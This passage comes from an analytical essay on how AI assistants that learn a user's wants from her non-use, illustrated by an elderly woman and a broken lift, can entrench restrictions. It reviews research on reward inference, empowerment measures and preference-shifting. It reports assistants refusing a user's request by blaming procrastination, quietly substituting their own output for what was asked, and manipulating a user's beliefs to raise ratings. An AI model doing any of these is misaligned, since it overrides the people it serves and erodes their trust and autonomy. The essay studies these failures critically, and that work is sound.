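Suppose, again with invented values, that staying in is worth 0 to Ana, and the assistant thinks going out is worth either 1 or −1 to her. It wrongly believes that she could have gone out while the lift was broken. On that assumption, the chance that she stays in on a given day is 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, if she values going out, and 73% if she dislikes it. Each day indoors multiplies the assistant's odds that she dislikes going out by about 2.7. After ten days, the odds are about 22,000 times higher.

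If the assistant had known that staying in was her only option, the chance of her staying in would have been 100% under either theory, so seeing her do it for ten days or two years would not have changed the odds between the theories.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan tested such mistakes with simulated people who had to cross a grid containing lava. Each person took the best route available to her. A simulated robot inferred what she wanted from that choice, but assumed she had a different list of routes. They measured how much worse the robot served her real wants than it would have with the right list.

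Most of the mistakes did no harm, but a few were disastrous. The worst came when the robot's list included a better route that she didn't have and left out some that she did. The average loss in that case was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list included all her real routes plus the extra ones. In the most extreme cases, her choice was the worst route on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

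Freedman, Shah and Dragan therefore suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options. If the robot's list of Ana's options includes all her real ones, it will usually include at least one that is worse than the one she chose, which stops the robot from getting her wants exactly backwards. But they point out that this protection requires her to have had more than one option, and Ana had only one while the lift was broken.

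Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite. They prove that, when people always choose their best option, a robot that overestimates what someone can do may become certain of the wrong preference, while one that underestimates it will, at worst, learn nothing. For long non-use, underestimating seems the better mistake. But an assistant that always assumed Ana couldn't go out would never learn that she didn't want to, and would keep offering help she had no use for.

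Nor can the assistant wait for her to show everything she is able to do, because people don't demonstrate abilities they have no wish to use. In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, someone steering a robot arm can either tilt a coffee cup or overturn it. Because they are trying not to overturn it, the chance that they do so even once in 50 attempts is at most 29%.

A better remedy is to count only the days on which the option was open. Recommender systems already do something similar. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* points out that New Yorkers see only New York restaurants, so a model that uses location shouldn't treat a Las Vegas diner they have never visited as one they rejected. Researchers in that field describe such data as missing not at random, and *Retrievable but Unencountered* applies the idea to library e-books with no recorded use. For Ana, the count should start on the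 day she learned that the lift was working, because non-use in the two years before that isn't evidence of what she wants.

Even then, the assistant might not know which options she has in mind. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) considers people who plan with a simplified picture of their situation, and argues that an observer must infer both that picture and what they want. After two years of stairs, Ana may still picture five flights of them on a trip to the market, even though she has heard about the repair.

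An assistant can try to learn what a person wants and what she can do together. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) recruited 28 people to fill shopping lists with a robot that didn't know what was on them. Neither the person nor the robot could pick up every item, and people could signal that they wanted an item they couldn't take. Pairs whose robot estimated the person's abilities did better over the last three rounds than pairs whose robot ignored them.

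That robot learned about people's abilities by watching their attempts succeed or fail, so it would have learned nothing from someone who never tried. The researchers had also told the participants what they could and couldn't pick up. Someone with learned helplessness might signal "I want this but can't" when she can, and someone with an adaptive preference wouldn't signal at all.

### How far off can the assistant be?

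Designers will never describe Ana's situation perfectly, and even small mistakes can do serious harm. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, under the three most common models of how people choose, a tiny error about what a person's actions would lead to can make the inferred wants nearly unrelated to her real ones.

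They also find that a system can tolerate some uncertainty about a person's wants if it uses them only in the surroundings where it learned them. This is not guaranteed in new surroundings. An assistant that learned Ana's wants while the lift was broken could predict her behaviour perfectly during that time, yet be quite wrong about her once the lift was repaired.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct cases where a small error ruins the result, but think such cases are unlikely in practice. Under certain conditions, the expected error in the inferred wants grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. One condition is, roughly, that as a want grows, the chance that someone does a given thing doesn't fall and then rise. In simulations and with recordings of people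 playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors about wants.

This hopeful result is little comfort in Ana's case, because Hong and colleagues also assume that a single set of wants best fits the behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that this is seldom true. It is false for someone who stays in every day, since all four explanations fit that behaviour equally well. The result is more relevant to people who are still trying, like the person with the joystick and the coffee cup, whose choices at least vary with what they want.

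### What a test of ability would add

A direct test, such as the walk to the corner with a physiotherapist, would show what happens when Ana tries. It could therefore distinguish inability from helplessness, which watching her or asking her can't do reliably.

The test wouldn't rule out that Ana can go out now but lost the wish to during the time she couldn't. In the example, suppose everyone passes except the 15 unable people who said no. Removing them raises the chance of disinterest from 61% to 64% and of adaptive preference from 29% to 31%.

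## How an assistant that trusts non-use can keep a restriction in place

After the walk to the corner, the assistant still doesn't know whether Ana has lost interest in going out, but every week it has to decide whether to suggest an outing. Its decision affects what she does, and it then uses what she does as evidence for its next decision. A neighbour across the street could wrongly conclude that Ana likes staying in without affecting her, but if the assistant makes the same mistake, it stops suggesting outings, and she may then go out less.

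### Counting silence as refusal

Suppose the assistant keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much Ana wants to go out, and uses it as the chance of suggesting an outing in a given week. The estimate starts at 1. Ana goes out only when the assistant suggests it, and she accepts 60% of its suggestions. At the end of each week the assistant records a 1 if she went out and a 0 if she didn't, and then updates:

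new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × record

The 0.2 is the learning rate, which sets how far a single week can move the estimate.

The problem is that when the assistant suggests nothing and Ana stays in, it records a 0, as if she had refused. If the estimate is 0.5, the chance of a suggestion is also 0.5, and the chance that Ana goes out is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. On average, the new estimate will be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, which is 8% lower. The average fall is 8% whatever the starting estimate.

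An assistant that skips the update in weeks without a suggestion avoids this. Its estimate varies from week to week but settles around 0.6, the share of offers she accepts.

| Weeks | Average estimate if weeks without an offer count as refusals | Approximate estimate if only weeks with an offer count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 13 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 26 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 52 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

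Ana's interest stays the same throughout, but in half a year she goes out about 7 times with the assistant that counts silence as refusal and about 11 times with the one that counts only offers. She would go out about 16 times with an assistant that asked every week.

The estimate falls toward zero for everyone who ever declines an offer, including keener people. For someone who accepts nine offers in ten, it falls by only 2% a week, but that still brings it down to 0.35 after a year.

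Counting only offers isn't enough if the assistant was already running while the lift was broken. Ana would have refused every suggestion then, and each refusal multiplies the estimate by 0.8. In two years the assistant would make about 14 offers and end with an estimate of 0.04. After the repair, Ana would wait 23 weeks on average for the next offer. As with days indoors, only offers she could have accepted should count. A designer could add a minimum, such as one suggestion a month, so that a low estimate can always recover. But someone who has really lost interest would then hear about the market twelve times a year.

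The example so far assumes that Ana accepts 60% of offers however rarely she goes out. But people can get worse at things they stop doing, as in the stroke simulation, where an underused arm lost its remaining skill. Suppose Ana's chance of accepting drops by 2% with each week she stays in. With the assistant that counts silence as refusal, she stays in for about 20 of the first 26 weeks, and her chance of accepting falls from 60% to about 40%. A sceptical friend who then checked the assistant's estimate by inviting her out would find that she had become less keen. Switching to a better counting rule wouldn't reveal what had happened, because 40% would by then be the correct figure.

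### Software that learns from what people did before

Microsoft Word once had adaptive menus, which showed the commands a person used often and hid the others behind an extra click. In a study of 53 Word users, many wanted unused functions tucked away, but most were uncomfortable with removing them altogether. A hidden command is still available, but it is harder to click, and someone who never knew it existed has no reason to open the longer menu. The click count will therefore keep supporting the decision to hide it.

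AI assistants now draw on much richer records. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that infers a user's current preferences from what the user has said and done. In its example, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents that retrieve only fragments, such as old purchases and a bad review, order the wrong wine or none. *HabitusMem* instead stores beliefs inferred from the whole history, which can cover the user's current circumstances and constraints as well as preferences.

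That could help Ana if the memory included "the lift was broken until March" next to her refusals. Without that note, the assistant would treat two years of refused outings like the refused Penfolds and record a dislike of the market that Ana never had.

An assistant may also stick to its picture of a person after she has asked for something else. Yang (2026) calls this relational schema lock-in in *When History Overrides Intent*, a study of 118 reports selected from public posts and app reviews. In one report, a user asked for a last image prompt. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts, attributed the request to procrastination and refused. Selected complaints can't show how common this is, and an assistant that reminds people of a rule they asked it to enforce is doing what they asked.

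Yang then tested how such interventions affect what people do in an experiment with 360 participants. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task. When it instead wrote a letter suspending something it had been told to cancel, almost as many people as usual sent a letter, and 75.0% sent the assistant's version. Eleven of them still said at the end that they had wanted to cancel. So if Ana asked for a taxi to the market after two years of saying no, an assistant like this might order her vegetables for delivery instead, and she might well accept them. But Yang's participants hadn't got used to a restriction, so the experiment shows only that a substitute can displace a request.

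Ana would find such a mistake hard to correct because, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, people see the conversation but not always the profile behind it. The paper describes "feedback-loop tightening", in which observing a user, adapting to her and influencing her again become more closely connected. This can happen without retraining the underlying model, because stored notes are enough, and the offer loop needs only one stored number. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads them to revise those preferences.

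### A model of the pull towards the past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this influence. The assistant's picture of its user is a moving average of her past values, which is the same kind of update as in the offer loop. The user's own values move towards whatever suits her present circumstances, but the assistant also pulls them back towards its picture of her. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the two updates are:

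new value = old value + a × (what suits her now − old value) + b × (assistant's picture − old value)

new picture = (1 − c) × old picture + c × old value

Here a is how fast she learns from experience, b is how strongly the assistant influences her, and c is how fast it updates its picture.

Suppose Ana's wish to go out is 0 when the lift reopens, and her new circumstances would support a wish of 1. With invented settings of a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.05, her wish reaches only 0.29 after ten steps, compared with 0.65 without the assistant. It eventually reaches 1 because the assistant slowly updates its picture of her. If the picture never changed (c = 0), her wish would never rise above 0.25.

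In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their situation. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap. Ana could keep using her assistant for years because it agrees with her that she is happier indoors.

These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody measured the strength of the pull. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, but that doesn't show how strongly an assistant could influence someone's wish to leave her flat. If b is small, the delay is small too.

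### When the help goes away

An assistant can also weaken people's habit of trying by doing things for them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

In their first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning. On the last three, the people who had used the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout, and they skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

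Part of that difference may come from who was left in each group. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, included a test before the AI appeared and gave the comparison group a sidebar that was later removed. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the comparison group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

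The loss of persistence seemed to be concentrated in the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less inclined to persist anyway.

The help lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the test came straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or grows over two years. They do show how an assistant could cause the non-use it later observes. If it has Ana's shopping delivered every week, she loses a reason to go out and the practice she would get from doing so.

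### Measuring options instead of wants

All these systems use a person's past to learn what she wants. An assistant with an empowerment objective doesn't need to know what she wants, but its designer has to decide how to measure what she can bring about.

The best-known measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005 as a channel capacity. In engineering, this is the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. Here the channel runs from a person's actions to the later state of the world. If her actions can reliably lead to two different results, such as being at home or at the market, her empowerment is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. With four results it is 2 bits, and if she ends up at home whatever she does, it is 0. Chance lowers the figure, so a lift that works only half the time adds less to her empowerment than a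 reliable one.

Capacity is a maximum over every way Ana might behave, so it doesn't depend on how she actually behaves. A working lift therefore scores the same on the day of the repair and after she has spent sixty days indoors. But capacity also doesn't depend on whether a result matters to anyone. In an example from Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig's *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), a robot can either let a person reach any of four goals, or block the goals and give her seven switches to flip. Over three steps the switches provide 9 bits and the goals about 3.7, so a robot that maximises capacity picks the switches and leaves every goal out of reach. A wall of lamps that Ana could switch on and off could likewise score higher than the lift.

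Capacity is also hard to compute, so recent assistants often use a substitute, effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how she actually behaves. As a result, long non-use matters again, even if the lift works and Ana can go out whenever she tries.

| How often she goes out, at random | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|
| Every other day | 1 bit |
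| One day in ten | 0.47 bits |
| Never | 0 bits |

The figure is also 0 with the lift broken, so an assistant that had watched Ana for sixty days would gain nothing by this measure from getting the lift repaired.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calculates a person's effective empowerment from her actual behaviour, so a key to a locked room adds nothing to her score if she never uses it. This conflicts with the paper's own example of two locked rooms, which suggests that the person with a key has more effective empowerment even if she chooses not to leave. In simulations, assistants trained to raise one user's effective empowerment lowered a bystander's in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions. An assistant that held the lift on the fifth floor for Ana could similarly lower Tomás's on the fourth. The simulated bystanders never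 adapted to being shut out, so the study can't show whether a real one would stop trying.

### An assistant that does the predictable part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that completes computer programs. They had a language model estimate how likely each continuation of a program was, then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to write what almost anyone would have written next and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make.

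Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person versus 333. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the untrained assistant, and deleted less of what they accepted.

This works for programs because the predictable parts are mostly routine. In Ana's life, the predictable part is staying in on Saturday. Ellis and colleagues expect that future assistants could predict what a person will do and do it for her. Such an assistant would order Ana's groceries on Friday, before she had thought about the market. A programmer can delete a bad suggestion with one key, but Ana might never notice that she had a choice. The study was also too short to show whether programmers get worse at writing the parts they leave to the assistant.

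### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that includes goals. Their robot has a list of goals the person might have, and it doesn't try to work out which one she does have. For each goal, it estimates the chance that she would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is:

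power = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of chance^z)

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of conditions. For example, adding a goal she cannot reach must not change the result, and making a likely goal more likely at the expense of an unlikely one must raise it. This last condition requires z to be greater than 1, and they suggest 2. Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of two goals she chooses then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who gets one or the other by a coin toss, whatever she does, has log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit.

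Suppose Ana has three possible goals. She is certain to manage a quiet day at home, has a 0.9 chance of getting a friend to come for tea, and has a 0.6 chance of going out alone. With the lift working, her power is log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.36) = 1.12 bits. With the lift broken, she can't go out alone, so her power falls to log₂(1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits. The lift adds 0.26 bits to her power.

If a robot pursues this objective and its model of the world includes a way to get the lift repaired, it gains those 0.26 bits by having it repaired, even if nobody asks. It would do so for tenants who had stopped ringing the owner and for those who had come to think the market overpriced.

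This depends on the chance of 0.6, which the robot must get from a model of how Ana would behave if she wanted to go out. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) models a person as acting partly from habit and partly by weighing her options. The 2026 paper gives the same mixture as an example. A record of non-use may be the easiest one to get for learning the habits, though the 2026 paper doesn't tell designers to use it, and Ana's record contains no day on which she tried to go out.

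Suppose the designer does use it, so that the modelled Ana stays in whenever habit decides, even if her goal is to go out. For a single outing:

| Share of decisions the model leaves to habit | Modelled chance of going out | Apparent value of the lift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.26 bits |
| Half | 0.3 | 0.07 bits |
| Nine in ten | 0.06 | 0.003 bits |
| All | 0 | 0 bits |

Squaring makes small chances count for almost nothing. In the last row, the condition about unreachable goals removes going out from the calculation, so Ana appears to lose nothing when the lift is closed, although she actually loses 0.26 bits. Heitzig and Potham also let social norms shape the habits. If the neighbours expect a widow to stay at home, including that expectation in the model would also lower the apparent value of her lift.

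Their robot may also offer fewer options to people it considers bad at choosing. Suppose it decides how many options to show someone who tends to choose the better one but makes mistakes. With z = 2, the best number is about e^r − 1, where r measures how reliably she chooses, so she sees about six options when r is 2 and about two when r is 1. This protects people from long, confusing menus. But someone who is out of practice may look less reliable than she would be after a few tries, and a short menu gives her fewer chances to show that she can choose more reliably.

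### Letting inferred interest back in

A drawback of valuing every possible goal equally is that, if the list included keeping a horse, the robot would have a reason to make that possible for Ana as well. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest exploring a middle course, in which the robot weights each goal by its estimate of how likely the person is to have it, and updates the weights as it learns.

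Suppose that after sixty days the weights are 0.6 for staying at home, 0.39 for tea with a friend and 0.01 for going out. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.81 + 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.9195 with the lift working and 0.9159 without it. The logarithms of the two sums differ by 0.0057 bits, about a forty-sixth of the lift's earlier value.

The robot chooses its actions at random, with odds that favour higher scores. If it considers only Ana, and a plausible setting makes each extra tenth of a bit double the odds, the unweighted objective makes it about six times as likely to get the lift repaired as to leave it broken. With the weights, the two are about equally likely. The middle course brings back the problem that the objective was meant to avoid, because a weight of 0.01 learned from sixty days indoors is an inference from non-use.

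Heitzig and Potham mention in passing that the robot could also unlearn its weights over time. If the weights drifted back towards equality whenever the evidence was old, the lift would slowly regain its value, whereas time without evidence has the opposite effect in the offer loop.

### Flawed models of people

Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that the way a robot's model of human behaviour is trained, or the choice of goals to include, could produce a "convenient" but wrong model, and so a kind of wishful thinking. A model that assigns zero probability to Ana going out is convenient in this sense, because the robot can then ignore the lift without losing anything.

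Overestimating her ability would also harm her. If a month of accompanied walks raised her chance of managing alone from 0.6 to 0.9, her power would rise by 0.27 bits. A robot that wrongly estimated her chance was already 0.9 would calculate no gain from arranging the walks.

Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer to the problem of lost practice. A designer can make the robot assume that it might break down at any time. The robot then has a reason to avoid leaving people dependent on it, because their power would collapse if it stopped working. Such a robot would have some reason to teach Ana the bus route as well as order her taxis, though the strength of that reason would depend on how likely the designer assumed a breakdown to be. Heitzig and Potham worked out their results for small, stylised situations, and they call for tests with human subjects and independent attempts to find faults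 in the whole approach.

### Would a monitor notice?

Designers might accept an imperfect objective if something warned them when people were losing power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a monitor that calculates a score from two averages, using logs of how people interact with a system. The first is how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing. The second is how many goals on a list they achieve on a typical occasion, intended or not, which shows how often they would succeed by chance. The score is higher when the success rate is further from the chance rate. It is a lower limit on how much an observer could learn about people's goals from what happens.

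Ana has the same three possible goals as before. Suppose she pursues only the two indoor ones, succeeds every time, and achieves exactly one goal on each occasion. Her success rate is 100%, against a chance rate of one in three, so her score is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the highest possible with three goals. The score would be the same if the lift were broken, because none of her recorded attempts needed it.

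Now suppose the lift is broken and she pursues each goal equally often. A third of the time she tries to go out, fails, and has a quiet day at home instead. Her success rate falls to two in three while the chance rate stays at one in three, so the score drops to 0.33 bits. The monitor can detect a broken lift only while somebody keeps trying to use it.

The proof assumes that people are equally likely to pursue every goal on the list. Someone who has given up on one of them breaks that assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds for her log. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the score also depends on which goals are on the list and on somebody correctly labelling what each person was trying to do. Their other guarantee, which starts from individual power, applies to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

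How people's goals are labelled could make a large difference. If software infers goals from behaviour, it will record a day indoors as a successful attempt to stay in. If somebody asks Ana in the morning what she would like to do, and she says she'd love to go to the market but can't, the log will show a goal and a failure. Asking would catch learned helplessness and inability, but it would miss an adaptive preference, because she would no longer say she wanted to go out. Pooling the logs of the whole building would help detect adaptive preferences, as long as some tenants still wanted to go out.

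### The experiment nobody has run

No known experiment has tested whether an assistant that learns from non-use prolongs a restriction that people have come to accept. Researchers could run one in buildings where a lift has just started working again.

They could randomly assign each tenant one of three assistants. The first would count weeks without a suggestion as refusals, the second would count only its offers, and the third would suggest an outing every week. If every tenant starts with an estimate of 1 and keeps accepting 60% of offers, the offer loop would produce about 7, 11 and 16 outings, respectively, in six months.

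A difference in outings alone wouldn't show that the restriction had become entrenched, since people who go out only when asked will go out less if nobody asks. So after six months, all three assistants should suggest an outing every week for another two months. If the tenants whose assistant had stopped suggesting outings now accept as often as the others, the harm ended when the suggestions resumed. If they accept less often, the assistant has changed something in them, and the researchers could compare interviews and walking tests from before and after to see whether their wish to go out, their confidence or their ability to walk had declined.

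## Which wants an assistant should serve

Suppose the assistant knows for certain that Ana's preferences adapted: she used to love the market and lost interest because she couldn't get there for two years. The assistant still has to decide what to do about Saturday. It could go by what she wants now, what she wanted before the lift broke, or what she would want if she got used to going out again. It could also set her wants aside and keep a wide range of options open to her.

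### What she wants now

The best argument for serving Ana's present wants is that she has to live with the result. She can also correct the assistant when it misjudges those wants, but nobody can correct it about the wants of her past or imagined self. Serving present wants also protects people like Tomás, whose contentment outsiders are quick to explain away.

She stopped going to the stalls when the lift broke. In the worst case, the assistant orders her vegetables every Friday because she no longer minds, and she never finds out whether she would enjoy going again. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things an AI system might follow, from literal instructions to moral values. He raises three objections to following the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People want things that harm them, some want to interfere in other people's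 lives, and those who have had little to hope for learn to want little. An AI that served such preferences could be acting on data distorted by discrimination.

People's immediate reactions can also favour giving up control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to the average conversation. This may show that short-term ratings are a poor guide, or that many people really want someone else to decide.

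### What she wanted before the lift broke

Ana formed her old liking for the market while she was free to go or stay away, so the restriction can't have caused it. The liking is also her own, unlike an item on a philosopher's list of what people need.

But serving a person's earlier wants can also harm them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him long after he had come to hate it. Similarly, Ana may have discovered during her two years indoors that she loves painting, and an assistant that served her earlier wants would keep interrupting her on Saturday mornings.

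The assistant may also be wrong about which of her wants are the old ones. If her grandson installed it after the repair, her wants had already adapted by the time it began recording them.

As a compromise, the assistant could serve a weighted combination of Ana's past, present and expected future values. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should choose this way. Someone still has to set the weights, however. Ana's future values also depend on whether the assistant invites her out, so the values used to judge the invitation may exist only because of it.

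### What she would want if she went out again

This answer allows that Ana may underestimate how much she would enjoy the market, as people who had failed a test underestimated how good success would feel. The assistant could also check it by helping her go a few times and then asking her.

A person's wants can change without her learning anything. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that an AI could serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works when she has changed her mind because she learned something. But when her wants have adapted to her surroundings, they argue, the new wants are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Ana already knows what the market is like, so more facts won't settle which of her two attitudes is the real one.

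What she would want also depends on the experiences she has along the way. Her old love might revive after five sunny Saturdays with her sister but end for good after five wet ones alone. In the worst case, the assistant can justify almost anything, including sending her to the opera or into a convent, by claiming that she would like it once she was used to it, and she can't disprove the claim.

### Only a wide range of options

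An assistant can avoid guessing what a person wants by serving no particular want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed helping people by increasing their control over their surroundings, because inferring goals is hard when there are many candidates. The best argument for this approach is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). It shows that, under certain assumptions, raising a person's effective empowerment over a long enough period guarantees a minimum average level of success across all the goals she might have.

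An assistant that assumes every pattern of goals is equally likely ignores what Ana in particular wants. She wants tea with her friend on Thursday, and the assistant could give that up to make possible five other afternoons she doesn't care about. Measures such as Heitzig and Potham's individual power have the same weakness when they value every goal equally.

Somebody must decide which options matter. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a way to do this that builds on Sen and Nussbaum. In their account, an AI system benefits a person only weakly if it adds options that matter little, such as playing music without reaching for the telephone. It benefits her meaningfully if it improves her basic capabilities, such as bodily health, or helps her pursue her life plan, meaning the goals and values she holds after informed reflection.

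London and Heidari also set two limits on any system that affects her. If she can live above a minimum level in every basic capability, the system must leave her able to do so. For each of the best lives open to her, judged by her own values, it must leave her one at least as good.

This gives a clear answer about the lift, since being able to leave home affects several basic capabilities. The answer about the market is unclear because the market matters only if it is part of Ana's life plan, and London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. If her values have adapted, helping her back to the market may count as only a weak benefit.

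### Eight standards, each with a flaw

Most AI training uses a single reward function to represent what a person wants. In a formal model by Carroll and colleagues, that function can change over time, including because of the AI's own actions. A standard for the AI then has to specify which of the person's successive wants to use when judging its actions.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them, so he rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. After three, his ratings add up to +100, a better total than if the AI had left him alone. An AI that tries to maximise his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, even though he did not want this beforehand.

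Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards.

| The AI's actions should satisfy | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The wants she has at each moment | The AI gains by giving her wants that are easier to satisfy |
| The wants she ends up with | Any change is acceptable if she approves of it at the end |
| The wants she started with | The AI can hold her to them after she has good reason to change, or push her into a life she will hate |
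| The wants she would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| The wants she has at each moment, but without altering how they would have developed | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Her wants right now, ignoring all later effects | Some influence works at once, as clickbait does, and the AI becomes less capable |
| One set of wants that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still move her away from it |
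| Every set of wants she could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only thing that passes |

They conclude that each standard either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The last standard, their own proposal, would forbid even one reminder about the market, because if Ana has lost interest, the reminder would be a small nuisance with no benefit to her. It would allow the assistant to have the lift repaired if this cost her nothing.

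If Ana would dread the first outing and love the later ones, her case could have the same numbers as Bob's, yet most people would disapprove of converting Bob and approve of taking Ana to the market. Carroll and colleagues accept that the mathematics alone may not identify the right standard, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wants count.

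### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the search for a neutral standard is mistaken. They think influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should limit it. They object that the last standard in the table would often recommend doing nothing, and propose five constraints instead.

An assistant should avoid setting a person's momentary wants against her deeper commitments, and she should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it. The assistant should limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, and it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should focus on preserving her options.

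The accuracy constraint would stop the assistant from misleading Ana about the lift. If she already believed that it was still broken, the constraint would allow the assistant to correct her but not require it to. The constraint about looking back has the same flaw as the second standard in the table, since once the assistant has influenced Ana, she may endorse that influence. The cap on how far her preferences may shift is meant to prevent this, but its effect depends on the baseline the designer chooses.

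Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana's wish to go out is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay there if nobody did anything. The assistant's invitations raise it by 0.04 a week. Over ten weeks, the weekly differences from 0.1 add up to 0.04 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2.2. If the designer instead compares the assistant with a good friend, whose invitations would have raised her wish by 0.03 a week, the differences add up to 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 0.55. If the limit on this total is 1, the assistant may keep inviting her under the second comparison but not under the first.

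Kanwal and Tran let designers choose the comparison, and suggest comparing educational software with a human tutor. They admit that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. They don't specify the size of any limit, and they haven't tested the constraints on anyone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an assistant by whether it behaves as a good assistant would. It wouldn't claim to be certain what the user wants, and when their options were hard to compare, it would inform them without choosing for them. It would give their underlying values priority over passing requests, and let those values change without manipulating them. Everyone with a stake in such systems would have to negotiate the details. This standard fits what people expect of a human helper, but an assistant that meets it still has to decide whether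 to mention the market again after Ana has said no.

### When is another offer worth the nuisance?

In the earlier example, 310 people said no when the assistant asked. Of these, 90 had adapted and 30 were helpless or unable, so 39% were not simply uninterested. Only the 30 who were helpless or unable, 10% of those who said no, still wanted to go out.

Suppose the assistant asks all 310 people again, this time offering a friend's arm. One in five of those who weren't simply uninterested starts going out regularly, but all 310 have the nuisance of another question.

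| Whose gains count | People | Start going out again | Nuisances per person who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who still want to go out | 30 | 6 | 310 / 6 = 52 |
| Also people whose wants adapted | 120 | 24 | 310 / 24 = 13 |

If gains to people with adapted preferences count, the second offer is worth making when the benefit of regaining the option is more than 13 times the nuisance of one question. If only present wants count, the benefit must be more than 52 times the nuisance. Both rows use the same facts, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the ethical choice about what to count.

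The choice matters more the longer the restriction lasts. In the version of the example where 5% of the unable people who still want to go out lose that wish each month, the thresholds after two years are about 10 and 102. An assistant that serves only present wants therefore has less reason to ask as time passes, just as the building's owner had less reason to mend the lift. However, adapted people may be less likely to respond. If only one in twenty of them did, the thresholds in the table would be about 30 and 52, and the ethical choice would matter much less.

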